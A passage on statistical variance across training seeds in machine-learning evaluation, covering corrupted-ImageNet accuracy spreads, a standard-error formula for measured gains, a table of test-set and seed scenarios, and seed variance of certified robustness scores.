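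*Suppress and Diversify*, a recent paper, reports results for its method over eight seeds. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. The standard deviation on corrupted images is about 1 point, though the paper describes the variance as minimal. All eight runs beat the baseline's 32.9%, so the method probably helps, but a single run could have shown a gain anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7 points, depending on the seed.

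If s is the standard deviation between runs and each method has k runs, a cautious standard error for the gain is

√( SE_paired² + 2s²/k ).

It is cautious because the paired error already includes some of the variation between runs. In Jordan's experiments, independent mistakes on individual test images accounted for nearly all of the 0.15 points.

In the example with a gain of 3.0 points, the paired error was 1.04. The table shows how the total depends on the seeds, assuming the gain and the rate of disagreement stay the same with more images or runs.

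| Test images | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per method | Total standard error | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

When results vary by a full point between training runs, comparing one network per method on 1,000 images cannot establish the gain. Training three networks with each method helps more than testing ten times as many images.

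Three runs are too few to measure how much scores vary between runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to about six times it. It is better to run both the baseline and the new method at least five times.

Certified scores need repeated runs too, because a certificate applies to one trained network, and another network from the same recipe may have a very different score. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and the worst.
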